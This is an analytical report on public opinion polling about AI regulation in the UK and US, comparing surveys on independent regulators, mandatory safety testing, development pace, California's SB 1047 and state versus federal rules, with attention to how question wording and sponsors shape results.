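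The political differences are small, but most remained after Sippy and colleagues controlled for age, education, ethnicity, income and digital skills. Each step to the right on the scale lowered the odds of choosing either answer by about a tenth. A household income above £1,500 a month, adjusted for household size, raised those odds by about two-thirds. The comparison is imperfect because the first figure describes one step on a scale and the second a difference between two groups. Still, it suggests that regulation doesn't appeal mainly to the left, and that laws and regulators do less to reassure poorer people, who were more worried about AI.

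### A regulator with enforcement powers

In a September 2025 Ada Lovelace Institute poll of 1,928 adults, 89% supported an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers, according to CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation*. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 58% in the institute's survey ten months earlier. That survey asked people to choose from a list who should be *most* responsible, while the 89% measures support for one proposal, which people could give without rejecting any others.

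Respondents also had a reason to want a regulator that ministers don't control, as 84% feared that the government would put partnerships with large technology companies ahead of the public interest when making AI rules, TechRound reported. In an article for Global Government Forum, the institute's Imogen Parker argued that low trust in both government and companies makes independent oversight essential. The institute has a stake in that argument because it campaigns for stronger AI regulation, and it used the poll to criticise ministers. The results came out a day after the technology minister effectively ruled out a general AI bill for the foreseeable future, according to *UK public wants independent AI regulation and regulator, survey indicates* (Hersey, 2025).

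Even a poll that names a particular body can leave it unclear whether that body would be independent. Under the heading "Independent regulator", Diffusion's *UK AI Compass* reports that 78% would give real powers over AI safety to the AI Security Institute or a body like it. The report says philanthropic donors paid for the survey of 2,911 adults. But the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and answers to its ministers. Giving it legal powers would create a government regulator. Making it independent would take a further decision, which the question didn't cover.

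## Binding rules or voluntary promises

In June 2024, the AI Policy Institute asked voters to consider four approaches to AI, ranging from pausing the technology to letting companies develop it freely. It reported that 80% preferred mandatory safety measures for the most advanced models, with a government board certifying each new model before release. It also reported that 24% preferred to let companies regulate themselves and to prosecute illegal uses of their models. Those two figures alone add up to 104%, although the institute wrote that the question "forced voters to choose".

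The figures therefore can't come from a single vote in which each person picked one approach. The institute may have shown the approaches in pairs, as it did two years later, or asked voters to rank them, but it didn't explain this in its press release. It also reported there that 67%, 63% and 30% of voters "prefer" three policies from a list they had ranked, so it evidently doesn't use the word only for a first choice. Some voters must count towards both the 80% and the 24%, so the difference between the two figures is not a lead in the usual sense.

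### Required and voluntary review

The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll is easier to interpret because each question let respondents choose between two approaches or answer "not sure". The table gives the results in percent.

| Stricter option | Lighter option | Stricter | Lighter | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety measures | No rules for AI developers | 78 | 8 | 14 |
| Formal review before release | Companies test, government steps in after problems | 68 | 20 | 12 |
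| Required government review | Voluntary government review | 65 | 22 | 14 |
| Government-led standards | Company-led standards | 62 | 24 | 14 |
| Temporary ban on more powerful AI | No rules for AI developers | 63 | 17 | 19 |
| Temporary ban on more powerful AI | Mandatory safety measures | 21 | 66 | 13 |

The choice between required and voluntary review most directly measures support for binding rules, because the federal government does the testing in both cases. Voters preferred required review by 65% to 22%. They had just read a question about AI that could help with cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks, which may have raised support for required review. Support was lower among voters under 35, at 50%, according to the AI Policy Institute.

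The 78% for mandatory safety measures is higher partly because the alternative was no rules for developers, which only 8% wanted. When the lighter option included some testing or standards, 20% to 24% chose it. Company-led standards, the closest of these options to self-regulation, got the most support at 24%.

In two other questions, each about a single proposal, 71% supported a bill requiring companies to test their most powerful systems before release, and 59% supported the government's existing work with companies to test models. Among Democrats, the figures were 72% and 56%. The bill left the testing to companies, so Democrats may have preferred it because they were reluctant to trust testers who work for the Trump administration. If so, some people want testing to be required by law but would rather the current government didn't do it.

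### When rules slow AI down

In September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll asked about requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Eighty-six percent supported this and 9% opposed it. The question didn't specify who would write or enforce the standards.

Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that President Trump announced an agreement with technology executives the day before Quinnipiac published the results. The executives promised voluntary measures, including third-party safety assessments and stricter internal controls, in place of new federal rules. Quinnipiac had finished its 1,202 interviews two days before the announcement, so the 86% does not measure reactions to the deal.

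Slower development is a drawback only to people who want AI to advance quickly, and few do. In February 2026, 63% of adults thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). When Quinnipiac offered four options on pace, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and 47% wanted them to slow down. The remaining 23% chose one of the other two options or gave no answer. Many of the 86% probably saw a slowdown as a reason to support the standards.

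In a 2025 survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, Gallup similarly found that 80% of respondents would keep safety rules even if AI developed more slowly. The Project is a think-tank that wants the United States to stay ahead of China in technology, so it is unlikely that the survey was designed to produce that answer.

Support for stopping AI development depends heavily on the alternatives offered. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, so many people must have supported both. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, support for a temporary ban fell from 63% to 21% when mandatory safety measures replaced "no rules" as the alternative. CBS News' *Will AI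 harm humans?* (2026) reported in September that Americans wanted to slow development without stopping it.

### Competition with China and free speech

Some pollsters have mentioned a drawback of caution that people are more likely to care about, which is falling behind other countries. In December 2025, Fox News asked voters to choose between careful development to manage risks and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. About eight in ten chose careful development (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). This is strong evidence that most voters reject a popular argument for speed, but it doesn't show that they want binding rules, because a company could promise to be careful without a law requiring it.

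In Quinnipiac's poll, 81% put safety before innovation and 69% thought it important to stay ahead of China, so at least half of respondents must have held both views. Claims Journal noted that it was unclear which of the two they would put first.

People seem less willing to accept regulation that restricts speech. In a Morning Consult poll for the free-speech group FIRE (2025), voters put protecting free speech ahead of stopping deceptive content, and 81% were concerned that officials could abuse rules on AI in political messages to suppress criticism. Yet later that summer, 80% of Americans favoured banning deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings) from campaign advertisements, according to the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). People may support a specific ban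 while fearing broader powers over speech, and each sponsor's questions brought out one of those views.

### Whether AI needs more regulation

YouGov has asked Americans three times whether various industries should be more or less regulated. The table shows the answers for AI, in percent, from *Regulation of Industries* (2023 and 2024) and *Industry Regulation* (2026).

| Date | Much more | Somewhat more | No change | Less | Not sure |
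|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | 33 | 25 | 16 | 10 | 16 |
| September 2024 | 49 | 23 | 8 | 5 | 14 |
| March 2026 | 59 | 20 | 8 | 5 | 8 |

The share wanting more regulation rose from 58% to 79%. Between 2024 and 2026, it rose by 7 points while "not sure" fell by 6, which suggests that people who made up their minds mostly favoured more regulation. The 2023 polls on a federal agency had suggested that undecided people leaned against more regulation, but those polls were about creating a new body, which is a more specific commitment.

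Americans' support for more regulation varies by industry. In 2026, 59% wanted much more regulation of AI, compared with 44% for cryptocurrency, 24% for technology in general and 10% for railways. Among Republicans, 77% wanted at least somewhat more regulation of AI. These answers don't show what kind of regulation people had in mind, and a modest reporting rule would count as "more".

In early 2026, 65% of respondents thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, while 26% answered "about the right amount" and 8% "too much", according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026). Even among those who expected AI's effect on the country to be "very positive", 43% thought the government had done too little. By June and July, the overall figure was 68%, but the center could not distinguish the rise from chance.

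People who use AI often are only slightly less likely than non-users to want more regulation. In the summer survey, 63% of heavy users and 71% of non-users said there was too little, and the groups were small enough that chance could explain the gap. More heavy users than non-users were satisfied with the current amount (29% against 15%), and fewer thought there was already too much (6% against 13%). Support for regulation therefore doesn't come mainly from people who have never tried AI.

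AI experts share the public's concern about weak oversight, according to Pew Research Center (2025). Many people also doubt that regulation will work. In May 2026, two-thirds of adults thought government policy would probably or certainly not ensure AI is used appropriately (CBS News, *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*, 2026).

### Support after hearing the objections

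People may change a quick survey answer after hearing a good counter-argument. To test this, the Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland gives people a briefing and arguments from both sides before asking them to decide. Experts on each side review the material.

For *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Program for Public Consultation asked 1,202 adults from opt-in panels to consider a requirement for AI programs that make important decisions, such as who gets a loan, a job or medical cover. The programs would have to pass tests by the government or a tester it had verified before going into general use.

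Sixty-nine percent were convinced by the objection that federal officials could build their own political bias into the tests, and 64% by the objection that the private sector moves faster than government and had already voluntarily committed to testing its products. The arguments in favour convinced more people, at 77% to 84%. In the end, 79% favoured the requirement and 20% opposed it, so at least 43% found the case for voluntary testing convincing and still wanted a binding rule.

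The survey also asked people to rate the proposal from 0 to 10, with 5 meaning "just tolerable", and 70% rated it above 5. At least 9% therefore favoured the proposal but rated it no better than tolerable, which makes their support look less firm.

This is good evidence that support can persist after people read objections, but everyone read the arguments, so the survey can't show how many people changed their minds. The briefing also described harms from AI at length, and each exchange began with an argument for testing. Independents were less supportive than either party, at 63%. The proposal was about programs that make decisions on things like loans, so the result may not apply to a law on the most powerful general-purpose models.

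### Rival polls on California's safety bill

California's Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to take safety precautions and made them liable for catastrophic harm if they did not. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, after supporters and opponents had each published polls showing that the public agreed with them.

In July, AI Policy Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) found 59% support for the bill. A month later, the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, promoted Rosenblatt's *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (2024), which found 28% support. After criticism of its earlier polls, the institute wrote a new questionnaire with Dean Ball, a researcher sceptical of AI regulation. AI Policy Institute's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports that supporters outnumbered opponents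 by 2.5 to 1.

| Poll in 2024 | What respondents read | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, July | Safety tests and liability for catastrophic harm, with arguments from both sides | 59% | 20% |
| Rosenblatt, August | A new state agency, large fines for small startups and companies leaving California, with no argument in favour | 28% | 46% |
| AI Policy Institute and Ball, September | Safety protocols, audits, a new state board and lawsuits by the attorney general, with arguments from both sides | 62% | 25% |

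Rosenblatt's respondents had also just read that AI could bring California up to 11 million jobs. The description of the bill was misleading too. The American Prospect reported that the bill applied only to developers that spent more than $100 million on training a model, so it was unlikely to cover a small startup.

The institute's own wording was more favorable to the bill than the joint wording, but a majority supported the bill under both. In an early August poll without Ball, AI Policy Institute's *Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047, Disagree With Anthropic’s Proposed Changes* reported 65% support and 25% opposition. Under the joint wording, which included the objection that the bill could harm openly shared AI, 62% supported the bill and 25% opposed it. The institute found 70% support in late August, according to The American Prospect. The joint result is the best available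 evidence that most Californians would have backed the bill after a fair description. Rosenblatt's poll shows that a one-sided description could turn opinion against it, which matters because voters often hear about a bill from one side first.

In the early August poll, 17% of voters agreed with Anthropic's proposal to hold companies liable only after a catastrophe, while 69% wanted the state to enforce safety standards beforehand.

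Support fell as the questions became more political. In July, 59% supported the bill, but 47% wanted their representatives to vote for it, while "not sure" rose from 22% to 38%. In the joint poll, after reading who supported and opposed the bill, 48% sided with its supporters and 33% with its opponents. Among Democrats, 68% supported the bill itself, but 50% sided with its supporters. The named opponents included Nancy Pelosi, a leading Democrat, and the supporters included Elon Musk, so party loyalty may have mattered more to some people than what the bill said.

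### State laws and a national standard

The results of polls on whether states should make AI rules depend just as much on the question asked. In June 2025, Congress was considering a moratorium on state AI regulation. TechNet (2025), a technology industry group, reported that 69% of voters agreed that a patchwork of state laws would entrench large developers and make it harder for small companies to compete. The Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (2025) found that 55% of voters opposed the moratorium and 18% supported it that same June.

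In the Annenberg survey of early 2026, 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead in regulating AI and 15% wanted the states to do so. When the AI Policy Institute offered the option of letting states act until Congress passes a law, 50% chose it, and only 16% wanted to bar states from regulating AI. These results are compatible, since a person who dislikes having fifty sets of rules may still prefer them to having no rules.

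### How much AI affects votes

Most people who support binding rules may not base their vote on the issue. In the July 2024 California survey, 38% said they would be more likely to vote for a state representative who had supported SB 1047, 16% would be more likely to vote against one, and 47% said it would make no difference. People often overestimate how much a single bill would affect their vote, especially just after answering a dozen questions about it.

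AI became a key issue in the 2026 midterm elections, according to Claims Journal, but mainly because of data centres and fears about jobs. Many candidates in both parties campaigned against AI expansion. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 72% opposed a new data centre in their community, up from 65% in March.

In the Annenberg surveys too, opposition to nearby data centres rose from 49% to 61% between the spring and summer of 2026, while the share who thought the government had regulated AI too little barely changed. A candidate could respond to this opposition by blocking a data centre without supporting any safety requirement for AI models.

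In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, 74% of voters expected AI to become a more important political issue, though that doesn't mean they expected it to change their own vote.

Voters also have difficulty telling the parties apart on AI. In early 2026, Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight policy areas better or worse than Donald Trump. Twenty-four percent answered "about the same" on AI regulation, the highest share for any area. Democrats and Republicans disagreed sharply about who would have done better, but less than they did on the economy or immigration. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at Annenberg, saw an opportunity for whichever party could convince the public that its approach was right.
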